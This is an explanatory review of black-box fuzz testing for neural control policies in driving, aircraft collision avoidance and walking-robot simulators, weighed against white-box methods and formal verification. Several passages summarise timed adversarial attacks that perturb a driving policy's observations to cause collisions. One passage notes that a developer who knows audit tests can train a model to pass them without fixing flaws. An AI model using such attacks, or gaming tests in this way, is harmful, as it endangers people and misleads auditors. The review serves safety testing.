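# Black-box fuzz testing of deep-learning decision makers for catastrophic failures

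## Trained policies and fuzz testing

Fuzz testing finds faults by running a system on many automatically generated inputs and recording those that make it fail. Computer scientists developed it around 1990 for ordinary software. Since about 2021, researchers have also applied it to trained policies, which are models, usually neural networks, that choose one action after another to drive a car, keep aircraft apart or make a robot walk. The fuzzer runs the policy in a simulator from thousands of slightly different starting situations and records those that end in a catastrophe, such as a collision or a fall. In black-box fuzzing, the tester does not look inside the network.

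### Policies and the tasks they perform

For example, the policy in BipedalWalker, a standard research environment, controls a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross rough ground without falling. The Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* documentation describes the rules. At every time step, the policy receives 24 numbers that describe how the body is moving and turning, the position and speed of the joints, whether each leg touches the ground, and the distance to the terrain in ten directions. The policy returns four numbers between −1 and 1, which set the motor speed for each hip and knee. The simulator then computes the robot's movement and returns the next 24 numbers and a reward. The policy gains points for moving forward, loses a few for motor effort, and loses 100 for a fall.

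Researchers describe a task of this kind as a Markov decision process, which has four components:

- a set of states *S*, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions *A*, here all combinations of the four motor speeds;
- a transition function *T*, which gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) once the policy has taken action *a* in state *s*;
- a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each action taken in a state.

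The name refers to an assumption about *T*: the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A state therefore has to include speeds as well as positions, since positions alone don't show whether a robot in mid-stride is about to fall. Papers on policy testing often use "state" more loosely to mean whatever the policy observes. The walker's 24 numbers include no coordinates, so they don't describe the full state of the simulated world.

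A policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end, and its trajectory is the sequence of states along the way. The walker's episode ends when its body touches the ground, it passes the end of the track, or it reaches a step limit.

The cumulative reward is the sum of the rewards from all steps. A walker that reaches the far end collects more than 300 points, while one that falls after collecting 150 finishes with about 50. Training often maximises a discounted version of this sum, which Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, write as Σ γ^(t−1) r_t. Here r_t is the reward at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less.

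Developers train policies in several ways. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021), which introduced the first black-box fuzzer for such models, covered four of them. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and training favours those that bring more reward. In imitation learning, it copies the recorded behaviour of an expert, such as a human driver, which helps when nobody can write down a good reward function. In supervised learning, the network learns to reproduce existing labels that give the best action for each state. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends on what all of them do.

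None of these methods produces rules that a tester could read. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out that training has replaced coding as the source of the program's logic, and that most work on verifying neural networks concerns single calls to the network, such as classifying one image. A walking policy makes hundreds of calls in a row, and each action changes what it observes next.

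### Fuzzing ordinary software

Programmers knew in the 1950s, when programs were on punch cards, that random input exposes faults, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026). The word "fuzz" came later. Barton Miller assigned fuzz testing as a project to his graduate class in the autumn of 1988, according to the University of Wisconsin's page on the work. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) traces the idea to a stormy night when rain caused noise on a dial-up telephone line. The noise put stray characters into one author's commands, and the authors were surprised that these crashed basic programs. They wrote a generator of random characters and fed its output to 88 utility programs across seven versions of Unix. Between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung, depending on the system.

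Their standard of failure was deliberately coarse. A crash was an abnormal termination that left a memory dump, and a hang was an apparently endless loop. Every other run passed, even if its output was wrong. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) treats the result as the baseline for the three decades of research that followed. In that framing, blind random input finds bugs at some rate *r*, and the research question is what kind of feedback raises the rate to *k* times *r* and how large *k* can get.

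Most approaches build new test inputs from existing ones. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han et al., 2018) defines a seed as an input that the fuzzer modifies to produce new test cases. The fuzzer keeps its seeds in a pool, or corpus. Each modification is called a mutation, such as flipping a bit or deleting a character. A bug oracle decides whether a run counts as a failure. A campaign is one complete use of the fuzzer on one program.

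Code coverage records which parts of the program a run has executed, and a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a mutated input if it reaches code that no earlier input reached. Energy is the likelihood that the fuzzer picks a given seed for the next mutation. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer from 2013, gives more energy to seeds that are short, run quickly and often lead to new coverage. A later variant sets the energy of a seed *s* to 1/*f*(*p*(*s*))^*a*, where *p*(*s*) is the path that *s* takes through the program, *f* counts how many generated inputs have taken that path, and *a* sets how strongly the fuzzer favours rare paths.

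*Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book, shows the value of coverage with a six-line program. The program checks the first four characters of its input one at a time and crashes only if they are "bad!", whatever follows them. Starting from the seed "good", a fuzzer without coverage feedback tried 30,000 mutated inputs and never got beyond the second check. With coverage feedback and the same number of inputs, the corpus grew to "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u". Each new seed passes one more check than the one before, and the last is one character away from the crash. The intermediate inputs don't cause a crash, but they give the next mutation a better place to start. Policy fuzzers depend on finding something that plays the same role.

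### Levels of access

Manès and colleagues sort fuzzers by how much of a program's internals they observe. A white-box fuzzer analyses the internals, often by solving for an input that would send execution down a chosen path, which is systematic but slow. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs. Grey-box fuzzers such as AFL fall in between, using little computation to collect partial information, such as rough counts of the branches a run has taken. Manès and colleagues concede that the borders are not sharp, since a black-box fuzzer may also collect some information about its runs.

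A neural policy's interior consists of its weights, its activations (the values its units take during a call) and its gradients (how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly). *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes white-box attacks that use gradients to find small changes to an observation that will mislead the policy. A black-box tester uses none of these internals. Pang and colleagues assume that the formulas behind the environment's transitions and rewards are also hidden. The fuzzer can only set up a scenario, run the policy, and record the trajectory and the cumulative reward.

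### From programs to policies

The parts of a software fuzzer carry over to policies as follows.

| Part | Software fuzzer | Policy fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Test input | A file or a string of characters | A scenario: the starting situation of an episode |
| Corpus | Inputs to mutate further | Scenarios to mutate further |
| Mutation | Flip, insert or delete a character | Shift a vehicle slightly, or change a stretch of ground |
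| One test | One execution of the program | One episode, often hundreds of steps long |
| Energy | High for seeds that often lead to new code | High, for example, where a small change to the scenario alters the outcome a lot |
| Coverage | Branches of code executed | Novelty of the trajectory |
| Oracle | Abnormal termination | A collision or a fall |

The largest gap is in the row on coverage. Different inputs to a program execute different branches, but a typical neural network performs the same sequence of arithmetic for a steady stride as for a stumble, so code coverage cannot distinguish the two. Policy fuzzers therefore measure novelty in the simulated world. MDPFuzz, by Pang and colleagues, estimates how unusual a trajectory is compared with earlier ones. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CureFuzz, which trains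 a small network whose prediction errors are larger on unfamiliar states.

Fuzzing a policy is also slower. The textbook's 30,000 inputs took about a third of a second, though on a toy program. Pang and colleagues report thousands of mutations in twelve hours, because the simulator has to play out every episode step by step. The tester also controls only the beginning of each test. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, stress that the test case is the initial configuration of the environment, not the input that the policy receives at each step. They change nothing after the policy's first action, so that the run stays realistic. A mutation therefore affects the outcome only through a long chain of the policy's own decisions, and a well-trained policy can recover from a poor decision.

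The meaning of "crash" also changes. Miller and colleagues could trace their crashes to common programming mistakes. When the walker falls, the software is running as written, and the fall is an event in the simulated world. Someone has to decide which events count as crashes in each environment, and there is no single line of code to correct afterwards. A fall also doesn't prove that the policy was at fault, because some terrain might make any walker fall.

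Manès and colleagues define fuzzing by its use of inputs beyond those the program expects, and much of software fuzzing's success comes from malformed files. Policy fuzzers cannot use invalid starting states in the same way, because these can cause failures whatever the policy does, as when a car starts inside a wall. Pang and colleagues instead keep every mutated scenario within the range of legitimate starting states.

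### One turn of the loop

In MDPFuzz, a scenario for the walker is a track, described as a sequence of ground types such as flat, stairs, flat, stump. The fuzzer first spends two hours sampling random tracks and running the policy on them, which fills the corpus and gives each seed an energy. It then repeats the same cycle.

The fuzzer picks a track from the corpus, with high-energy tracks more likely to be chosen, and makes a small random change, such as turning a flight of stairs into a stump. It places the robot at the start and lets the policy walk until the robot falls or the episode reaches its step limit. If the oracle detects a fall, the fuzzer adds the new track to the list of crashes.

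If the robot stays upright, the fuzzer adds the new track to the corpus when the cumulative reward was lower than on the original track or the trajectory was unlike those already recorded. Otherwise, it discards the track. A lower reward suggests that the robot had more trouble, so another small change might make it fall, much as "baof" led to "bad4u". After twelve hours, the fuzzer returns its list of crashes.

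Most test runs end without a crash, at least when the policy is good. The walking policy that Kang and colleagues used in their experiments falls in 1.6% of randomly drawn scenarios.

### The recurring environments and fuzzers

Four environments appear again and again in this research:

- CARLA is an open-source driving simulator in which the policy steers a car through city traffic from camera images.
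- ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for aircraft; the version that researchers test uses 45 small neural networks to choose between flying straight on and turning weakly or strongly to either side.
- BipedalWalker is the two-legged robot on rough ground.
- Cooperative Navigation, or Coop Navi, is a simple game in which three agents have to reach a set of landmarks without running into each other.

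Pang and colleagues used all four. They released MDPFuzz as a preprint in 2021 and published it at a software-testing conference in 2022, the date most later papers give. To test CureFuzz, He and colleagues used the same environments and policies, with MDPFuzz as one of their baselines. Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code, rewrote the fuzzer and ran it on the four original use cases and three more. By 2026, Kang and colleagues had compared five competing methods with plain random testing under common settings.

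## The argument for testing a policy from the outside

A black-box fuzzer does not use a driving policy's weights, even though the policy's developer has all of them. The case for testing this way rests on five claims: testers often cannot obtain the internals; the internals reveal little about failure; catastrophes arise from the interaction of policy and environment; simulators provide no gradients to guide a search; and one black-box tool can test many kinds of policy. Some of these claims support running whole episodes but not ignoring the weights, since a tester can run whole episodes and still use the weights.

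### Internals are often out of reach

He and colleagues consider a customer who uses a policy through a vendor's service and never receives the network. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe the same difficulty with proprietary and third-party models.

This argument does not apply to developers, who have the weights. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) counts white-box methods as an advantage for the defence, because the people who repair a policy can usually look inside it and outside attackers usually cannot. A vendor that refuses to release its weights also has other options. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes interfaces that run an auditor's analysis on the vendor's servers without releasing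 the weights. It also proposes secure rooms on the vendor's premises, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person.

Such arrangements need the vendor's consent or a legal duty, and a customer may have neither. The claim therefore holds for many outsiders, but it covers a narrower situation than it first seems to. The typical case for black-box fuzzing is a policy that the tester can run freely but cannot open. A fuzzer has to run the policy thousands of times from starting situations the tester chooses, so a vendor who caps the number of queries, or whose service cannot be connected to a simulator, blocks black-box fuzzing as well. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) presents an attack that needs no knowledge of the network's structure but assumes a working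 copy or a substitute of both the policy and the environment.

### What the internals reveal about failure

If the internals were a poor guide to failure, even a developer would lose little by ignoring them. Most of the evidence that they are a poor guide comes from work on neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that become active during a run. Researchers proposed it as a counterpart to code coverage. *DeepTest* (2017) reported that neuron coverage varied with the steering output of driving networks, and concluded that searching for higher coverage could help find unusual cases.

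In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) examined neuron coverage on Mountain Car, a simple task in which an underpowered car must swing back and forth in a valley to reach the hilltop. They ran five rounds of 1,000 training episodes on each of two publicly available models with different architectures. High coverage did not indicate a capable policy. The model with the higher coverage in training (95% of units on average, against 86%) reached the hilltop in 42% of its test episodes, and the other in 77%. The correlation between coverage and cumulative reward was −0.06 for the first model and −0.56 for the second.

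This preliminary study examined two small networks, and their different architectures make the coverage comparison hard to interpret. Testers want to know whether scenarios that raise coverage expose more failures, which is slightly different from the question the study addressed. For testers, the correlation of −0.56 could even be encouraging, because coverage was higher where reward was lower, but it may only reflect how both changed during training.

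*Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (Tappler and Lorber, 2024) is more directly relevant to testers. Tappler and Lorber learned a Markov decision process from the game Super Mario Bros., used it to select test cases for a trained agent in several ways, and measured the failures and neuron activation that each set of tests produced. Better selection exposed more failures without producing high coverage. Together, the two studies give testers little reason to use neuron coverage as a guide.

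A policy's internals can be informative, even though neuron coverage is a crude summary of them. It records only whether units were active, not how strongly or in what combination. Pang and colleagues themselves found that activations differ between crash-triggering and normal states, and they used the difference to build a crash detector.

Casper, Killian and colleagues tested whether seeing a policy's internals helps an attacker in a simulated football game. They trained attacking policies to beat 20 fixed target policies. Some attackers saw only the game. Others also received the target's action probabilities and its estimate of future reward, the activations of its last hidden layer, or all of these. The attackers that saw the activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the black-box attackers did after 50 million. This tenfold reduction in training steps may not carry over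 to a fuzzer, which only sets the starting situation and so has less use for internals than an opponent that acts throughout a match. Still, the general claim that internals reveal little about failure is wrong, though it is sound as a narrower warning against neuron coverage.

### Catastrophes arise in a closed loop

A policy and its environment form a closed loop because each action changes what the policy observes next. Pang and colleagues use this to criticise earlier tests of neural networks, which counted an inconsistent output, such as a different steering angle for the same road in rain, as a failure. In their example, they force one sharp right turn on a driving policy in CARLA that is going almost straight. Over the next frames, the policy steers back and the drive continues normally.

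They then measured how often forced errors lead to a collision. They ran the policy 1,000 times from random starting situations, for ten seconds each at ten decisions per second. In randomly selected frames, they overrode the steering and turned it fully left or right.

| Share of decisions forced | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6.0% |
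| 50% | 11.5% |

Almost nine runs in ten still ended without a collision when half of all decisions were replaced by extreme steering. Pang and colleagues conclude that a test should look for the dangerous event itself. They add that MDPFuzz found 164 collisions by changing only the starting situation. That number comes from a twelve-hour search, while the table covers a fixed set of 1,000 runs, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of change is more dangerous.

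It is also easy to read too much into the experiment. Each forced decision lasts a tenth of a second, and if the direction varied from frame to frame, successive errors would partly cancel. Most importantly, the errors came at random moments, most of which probably left the car plenty of room to recover.

Research on adversarial attacks, which make small deliberate changes to what a policy observes, shows how much timing matters. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, illustrate it with the video game Pong. Misleading the policy while the ball is far from the paddle has no effect, but when the ball is about to arrive, one wrong move loses the point. To find such moments, they compute how strongly the policy prefers its best action to its worst:

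c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s)

*c* is near zero when every action is about equally good and large when one action is essential. The attack begins once *c* passes a threshold. Across five Atari games, this method reduced the reward as much as attacking at every step, with a quarter of the attacks.

Later methods needed far fewer attacked steps. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes two. The first trains a model to predict the next few states, uses it to compare the damage from each possible sequence of wrong actions, and attacks only when the predicted damage is large. It needed one attacked step in the driving game TORCS, where damage meant the car's distance from the centre of the road, and two in Pong and Breakout. The second learns the timing by trial and error, and needed fewer than five steps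 in four simulated robot tasks.

The clearest collision figures come from *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated car has to turn left across traffic in an episode of at most 30 steps. A policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, had no collisions when left undisturbed. When a trained attacker could alter its observations in up to five steps, about 17% of a full episode, it collided in 82% of episodes with the smallest alterations and 90% with the largest. In the forced-steering experiment, even interfering with 25% of decisions caused collisions in only 6% of runs. Timing doesn't explain the whole gap, since the cars, the tasks and the kind of interference all differ, and a turn across traffic leaves less room for error. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) likewise note in *Sharpening the Spear* that the best time to attack at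 a junction is often while the car is crossing.

The forced-steering experiment therefore supports the claim about closed loops, but it does not show that isolated errors are harmless. A policy's own errors may also not be random. If it misjudges a crossing car, it will tend to misjudge similar ones, and it will do so when the error matters.

Zolfagharian and colleagues object that attacks on observations lead to unrealistic situations and test robustness to interference rather than whether the policy does its job. This is a good reason to prefer a fuzzer for testing ordinary driving with working sensors. But a fuzzer that changes only the starting situation never produces the disturbances caused by faulty sensors or a deliberate attacker, so the objection doesn't justify preferring one for those cases. The attack results may also understate the danger because, according to *STA* (2026),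 most attack methods alter the observation at each step independently and largely ignore longer-term effects.

None of this favours black-box testing in particular. Wei and colleagues' attacker plays out complete episodes but also uses the policy's gradients. The closed loop is a reason not to judge a policy by single outputs, but it does not determine how much of the network the tester should see.

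### Simulators usually give no gradients

A white-box test of an image classifier can follow a gradient from the output back to the pixels and change the image accordingly. For an episode, the tester would need to know how the final state depends on the starting state *s*₀. With a deterministic policy *a* = π(*s*) and a deterministic transition function *T*, the dependence builds up step by step:

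ds_(t+1)/ds₀ = (∂T/∂s + ∂T/∂a · ∂π/∂s) · ds_t/ds₀

The network's weights supply only ∂π/∂*s*, the change in the action when the observation changes. The other two derivatives describe how the simulated world responds, and Pang and colleagues point out that transition functions are often neither available nor differentiable. Without those derivatives, a tester can't work out from the weights which way to move a parked car to cause a collision.

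One way round the obstacle is to use a differentiable model of the environment. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used one to design a visual patch that steers a vehicle off course. Where no such model exists, a tester can train one, as Sun and colleagues did. However, they found that its reward predictions became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted, which is a serious limit when an episode lasts hundreds of steps.

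A white-box method can also work without the simulator's gradients. In the attack of Wei and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning policy learns by trial and error in the environment when to strike and which acceleration *u* to trick the car into. A separate routine then follows the gradient of the car's network for 50 short steps, looking for a small change δ to the observation that minimizes ‖u − π(s + δ)‖². The football attackers likewise used activations without any gradient through the game.

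Without these gradients, a fuzzer cannot use gradient descent to work directly back from a crash to the starting situation. That is a good reason to search by mutation, but it does not justify ignoring the policy's weights.

Two further objections to white-box methods concern the time and computation they require. He et al. suggest that networks with millions of parameters can make white-box testing overwhelming. Kang et al. write that adversarial testing is usually time-consuming because it relies on white-box information. The three policies in their experiments have between 134,000 and 1.5 million weights. Computing gradients through networks of that size is routine, even though nobody could read the weights by hand. Their experiments compare fuzzers only with each other and with random testing, so they don't measure how much time or computation white-box testing takes. In the football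 game, access to activations made the search much shorter.

### One tool for many kinds of policy

A black-box fuzzer doesn't use a network's internals, so it can test a policy however the developer built or trained it. Pang and colleagues and He and colleagues could therefore each use a single fuzzer on policies trained in four different ways. White-box tools depend more on the type of network. Mazouni and colleagues describe one verification method whose optimisations mostly apply only to networks with rectified linear units, and another that needs special treatment for networks with memory.

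This generality extends only to the network. Someone still has to write a scenario description, mutations and an oracle for each new environment. MDPFuzz also needs a cumulative reward, so someone testing an imitation-learning policy may have to supply a reward function that the developer never had.

Testing from the outside saves work on the second and every later policy in the same environment. A tester can reuse the same scenarios and oracle for this year's model and next year's, or for the models of two competing vendors, even if one is a single large network and the other switches between 45 small ones. This claim needs less qualification than the other four.

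### How black the box is

"Black-box" refers only to access to the policy, and the fuzzers use a good deal of other information. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz read the trajectory and the cumulative reward, and they need control over the simulated world to set the exact starting situation. Someone who tests a finished car on a track has much less information and control. If the reward is the function used in training, it also gives the fuzzer inside information about what the developer wanted the policy to achieve.

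STARLA, a method by Zolfagharian and colleagues, falls between black-box and white-box testing. They call it data-box testing because it uses the training data but not the network's internals. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates episodes, and its selection is guided by a machine-learning model that predicts which episodes contain a fault.

To make episodes comparable, STARLA groups similar states. It relies on Q-values, the policy's estimates of the total future reward for each possible action. Two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ belong to the same group if, for every action *a*,

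⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and *d* sets how coarse the groups are. With *d* = 1, a state with Q-values of 3.2 and 5.7 for two actions falls into the same group as one with 3.9 and 5.1, because both round up to 4 and 6. The reasoning is that the policy cannot tell such states apart in any way that affects its estimates.

The label "data-box" slightly understates the access STARLA needs, because the method uses the network's Q-values as well as its chosen action. A driving policy that returns only a steering angle doesn't reveal any. STARLA also assumes a limited set of discrete actions, which excludes the walking robot with its continuous motor speeds. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on two agents trained by Deep Q-Learning, one for Mountain Car and one for a pole-balancing task, and found more faults than random testing did with the same number of episodes.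 Q-values let the search identify which situations the policy treats as alike, but the method works for only one family of policies.

### Formal verification of the closed loop

Fuzzing can find crashes but cannot prove that none exist. Formal verification attempts such a proof, and its most popular test case has been the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The system began as a very large table of rules, which engineers compressed into neural networks a thousandth of its size. Most of the proofs concern single outputs, for example that the system commands a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that a network can satisfy such properties and still allow a collision, because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds and on every later command.

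They therefore verified the closed loop, working backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all collision states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million small regions.
2. For each region, they used the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the networks on each grid point, to see whether the system would really have given the command that leads to the collision. They discarded the states where it would not.
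4. They repeated this until no states remained, which proves that the collision cannot happen, or until they reached a state more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin. In that case, they replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

The method found real collisions in less than a minute. In one, the system's aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back into danger. When Bak and Tran restricted the system's aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the method proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes on a large server.

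The random simulations used for comparison ran in batches of 1.5 million encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch found about 17 collisions on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the altitude difference was changing, the average fell to 0.07 collisions per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters. In the level-flight case, random simulation found no collisions with the own aircraft flying faster than 453 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. This is strong evidence against relying on random simulation, but the comparison did not include a guided fuzzer.

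Verification also has limits. The proof assumes perfect sensors, an instant response to commands and an intruder that flies straight, and it checks for collisions only once per second. It covers a version of the system with rounded inputs rather than the original. The method is practical only because five numbers describe an encounter; a driving policy that uses camera images has too many possible inputs to list, even after rounding.

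Bak and Tran's method runs the networks without analysing their weights, so it treats the policy as a black box, just as MDPFuzz does. Unlike fuzzers, it needs exact knowledge of the environment. Among other methods that Mazouni and colleagues review, one needs the weights but no model of the environment, one needs both, and one treats the policy as a black box but requires a formal, executable model of the task.

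| Method | Needed from the policy | Needed from the environment |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz and CureFuzz | Actions | Choice of starting situation, states, cumulative reward |
| STARLA | Actions, Q-values, training data | A simulator to run episodes |
| Timed attack of Wei and colleagues | Actions, gradients | Power to alter observations during an episode |
| Football attackers of Casper, Killian and colleagues | Activations, action probabilities or value estimates | Control of the opponent |
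| Backward search of Bak and Tran | Outputs | Equations of motion |

### Audits with internal access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues make the broadest case against relying on outside testing. They discuss audits, which are structured evaluations meant to inform regulators or the public about a system's risks. Most of their examples are language and image models, but several of their arguments apply to policies.

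The most basic limit of black-box testing is that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the inputs nobody tried. Finding no crash in 100,000 scenarios does not prove that none exists. The result also depends on the choice of inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a test does find a failure, the main remedy it offers is further training on the failing examples, which may not remove the cause. Attacks that use access to the model's internals find failures more efficiently, and they also find some that a black-box search would be very unlikely to reach.

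*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a milder view. It calls black-box access the minimum that an informative audit requires, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system, does not depend on how that system works inside, and shows how it would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. But testing shows less about behavior in practice for a policy than for a chatbot, because an auditor can query the chatbot product itself, while a fuzzer observes the policy in a simulator and its results are only as faithful as that simulator.

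The critics' alternative, access to a network's internals, is also incomplete. Casper, Kolt and colleagues hope that understanding how a network works inside will one day provide evidence that certain failures cannot occur, but they acknowledge that scaling up such analysis is an open problem. Even a full understanding of a driving network would not rule out failures without a description of the traffic around it. At present, internal access gives auditors better ways to look for failures, but they can prove that none exist only in small, well-described environments.

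### Where the argument holds

The case for black-box fuzzing is strong when a buyer or regulator can run a policy but cannot inspect its internals. White-box testing is impossible in that situation, and the same black-box tests can be used to compare products from different vendors. The results may be unreliable, however, if the vendor knew the scenarios in advance.

A developer has practical reasons to test a policy with a black-box fuzzer. The fuzzer works on whole episodes, keeps to realistic situations and still works if the policy's architecture changes. These reasons justify using one even though the developer has access to the policy's internals and no good evidence that they are useless. If the policy also has to withstand faulty sensors or deliberate interference, it needs testing with white-box attacks as well.

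Claiming that a policy is safe requires more evidence than a search for crashes. For a system as compact as ACAS Xu, that evidence can be a closed-loop proof under stated assumptions. For a car that drives by camera, the realistic aim is to estimate how often it fails, and a fuzzer does not directly provide that estimate because it deliberately searches for failures.

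## Test scenarios and how they are mutated

A scenario's format limits which crashes a fuzzer can find. In most policy fuzzers, a scenario is a list of numbers that the simulator uses to build the starting situation, and a mutation changes some of those numbers.

### What a scenario contains

The table shows the main formats. Mazouni and Gotlieb give the length of the list for the four original environments, and the second CARLA format comes from Kang and colleagues.

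| Environment | What the scenario sets | Numbers in the list |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, original format | Positions and angles of 100 vehicles, including the tested car | 406 |
| CARLA, 2026 format | Start and end of the route, weather, state of the tested car, positions of the other vehicles | 66 |
| BipedalWalker | Sequence of ground types | 15 |
| Coop Navi | Positions of the three agents | 12 |
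| ACAS Xu | Positions and speeds of the two aircraft | 4 |

A fuzzer may not mutate every value in a list. Kang and colleagues mutate 63 of their 66 numbers in CARLA. The other three can differ between the 100 initial scenarios in each search, but mutation never changes them.

For continuous quantities, a mutation usually adds a small random amount. In CARLA, He and colleagues shift the positions and angles of the vehicles this way. Most of these shifts probably make no difference, because the tested car comes near only a few of the other 99 vehicles in a short drive. In other environments, mutations must swap one option for another. In Taxi, a grid world where the policy picks up and drops off passengers, Mazouni and Gotlieb change the taxi's position, the passenger's position or the destination.

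He and colleagues call the size of the mutation a critical factor. A mutation that is too small makes the new episode repeat the old one, while one that is too large produces a scenario with little in common with its parent, so the fuzzer loses the benefit of having chosen a promising seed. They reuse the mutation code of Pang and colleagues, which removes one possible source of difference when they compare the two fuzzers.

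### A BipedalWalker mutation by hand

The harder version of the walker's track has stairs, pits, stumps and rough ground, according to *TRACED* (2025), a paper on generating training environments. The paper's own test tracks include flights of five steps, pits 5 units long, and stumps 2 units high and 1 to 2 units wide.

Pang and colleagues mutate the order of the ground types under two rules. The first 20 frames of the track are flat, so that the robot doesn't fall at once, and a flat stretch separates any two hurdles, so that a robot that acts optimally can get past them. A shortened track might look like this:

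flat start, stairs, flat, stump, flat, pit, flat

Suppose that a mutation replaces one hurdle with a randomly drawn type. It selects the pit and draws "stairs":

flat start, stairs, flat, stump, flat, stairs, flat

The new track obeys both rules, so the fuzzer can run it. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, the robot exactly repeats its earlier walk until its distance sensors reach the new stairs. Changing the first hurdle instead would alter almost the whole episode.

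Two other draws show why the fuzzer needs rules and checks. If a pit replaced the flat stretch after the first stairs, the robot would go straight from the stairs into a pit with a stump on the far side, and perhaps no walker could cross that. And if the random draw to replace the existing pit produced "pit" again, the track would stay the same and the test would be wasted.

Even this simple format allows far more tracks than anyone can test. Four options for each of 15 entries would give 4¹⁵, or about 1.1 billion, combinations.

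### Why MDPFuzz changes only the start

Pang and colleagues change only the start of a drive, so the simulator's own physics produces everything that follows. In a preliminary trial, they found that changing the surroundings mid-drive can affect the car's steering, but they rejected this approach because each state in an episode has to follow from the one before. If a van suddenly appears in the lane between two frames, the policy faces something that cannot happen on a road, and a collision with the van may not indicate a real weakness.

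One of the crashes found in testing starts from an ordinary situation, with the tested car standing still and touching nothing. The policy accelerates without steering, although it could turn left or reverse, and the car hits a fence after five seconds.

The restriction excludes sudden events during the episode, such as a burst tyre or a pedestrian stepping into the road, unless the simulator produces them. A tester could include some of these events without breaking the continuity between states, for example by specifying in the scenario that a pedestrian starts to cross after four seconds and letting the simulator play out the crossing. Neither CARLA format in the table contains such an entry, so these events are missing partly because of the choice of format.

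The restriction also makes it hard to trigger failures that occur late in a run. If a policy handles the first two minutes of a route well but would fail at the last junction, the fuzzer has to find a starting state from which the policy reaches that junction at the wrong moment.

### Starting the policy near danger

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) avoids this problem by starting the policy partway through an episode. It calls a state bad if every policy that starts there is certain to end in an unsafe state. A boundary state is one from which a policy can still escape, but where at least one action can lead to a bad state.

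They looked for boundary states in Super Mario Bros. with a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it will go before trying another. The search doesn't involve the policy under test:

1. Starting at the beginning of the level, try one action after another.
2. When Mario loses a life, go back a step and try a different action. If every action from a state has failed, go back another step.
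3. Stop when Mario reaches the goal. The path without the abandoned branches is the reference trace.
4. Mark each state on the reference trace from which the search had entered a branch and had to return.

In a small example from the paper, action *a* leads from state s₁ to a branch where every path fails. The search returns to s₁, takes action *b* instead and eventually reaches the goal, so s₁ is a boundary state.

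If the game is partly random, one attempt at an action may not reveal all its consequences. The search therefore repeats each action *n* times:

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

Here *p* is the probability of the rarest outcome and *c* is the desired chance of seeing it at least once. For *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.9, *n* is 22. *c* applies to a single outcome, and the chance of seeing all of several equally rare outcomes is lower.

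Each test replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then gives the policy control for 40 steps. The test fails if Mario loses a life. Other tests hand over control a few steps earlier or later on the reference trace, or first try every combination of a few actions just before the boundary. Tappler and colleagues stay close to the trace because a policy that starts in a bad state cannot avoid failure.

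At the boundary states, the policy with the most available actions failed in about 38% of test runs, and a policy that could only run and jump to the right failed in 10%. Handing over control slightly earlier or later exposed failures that tests at the exact boundary missed. The search took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

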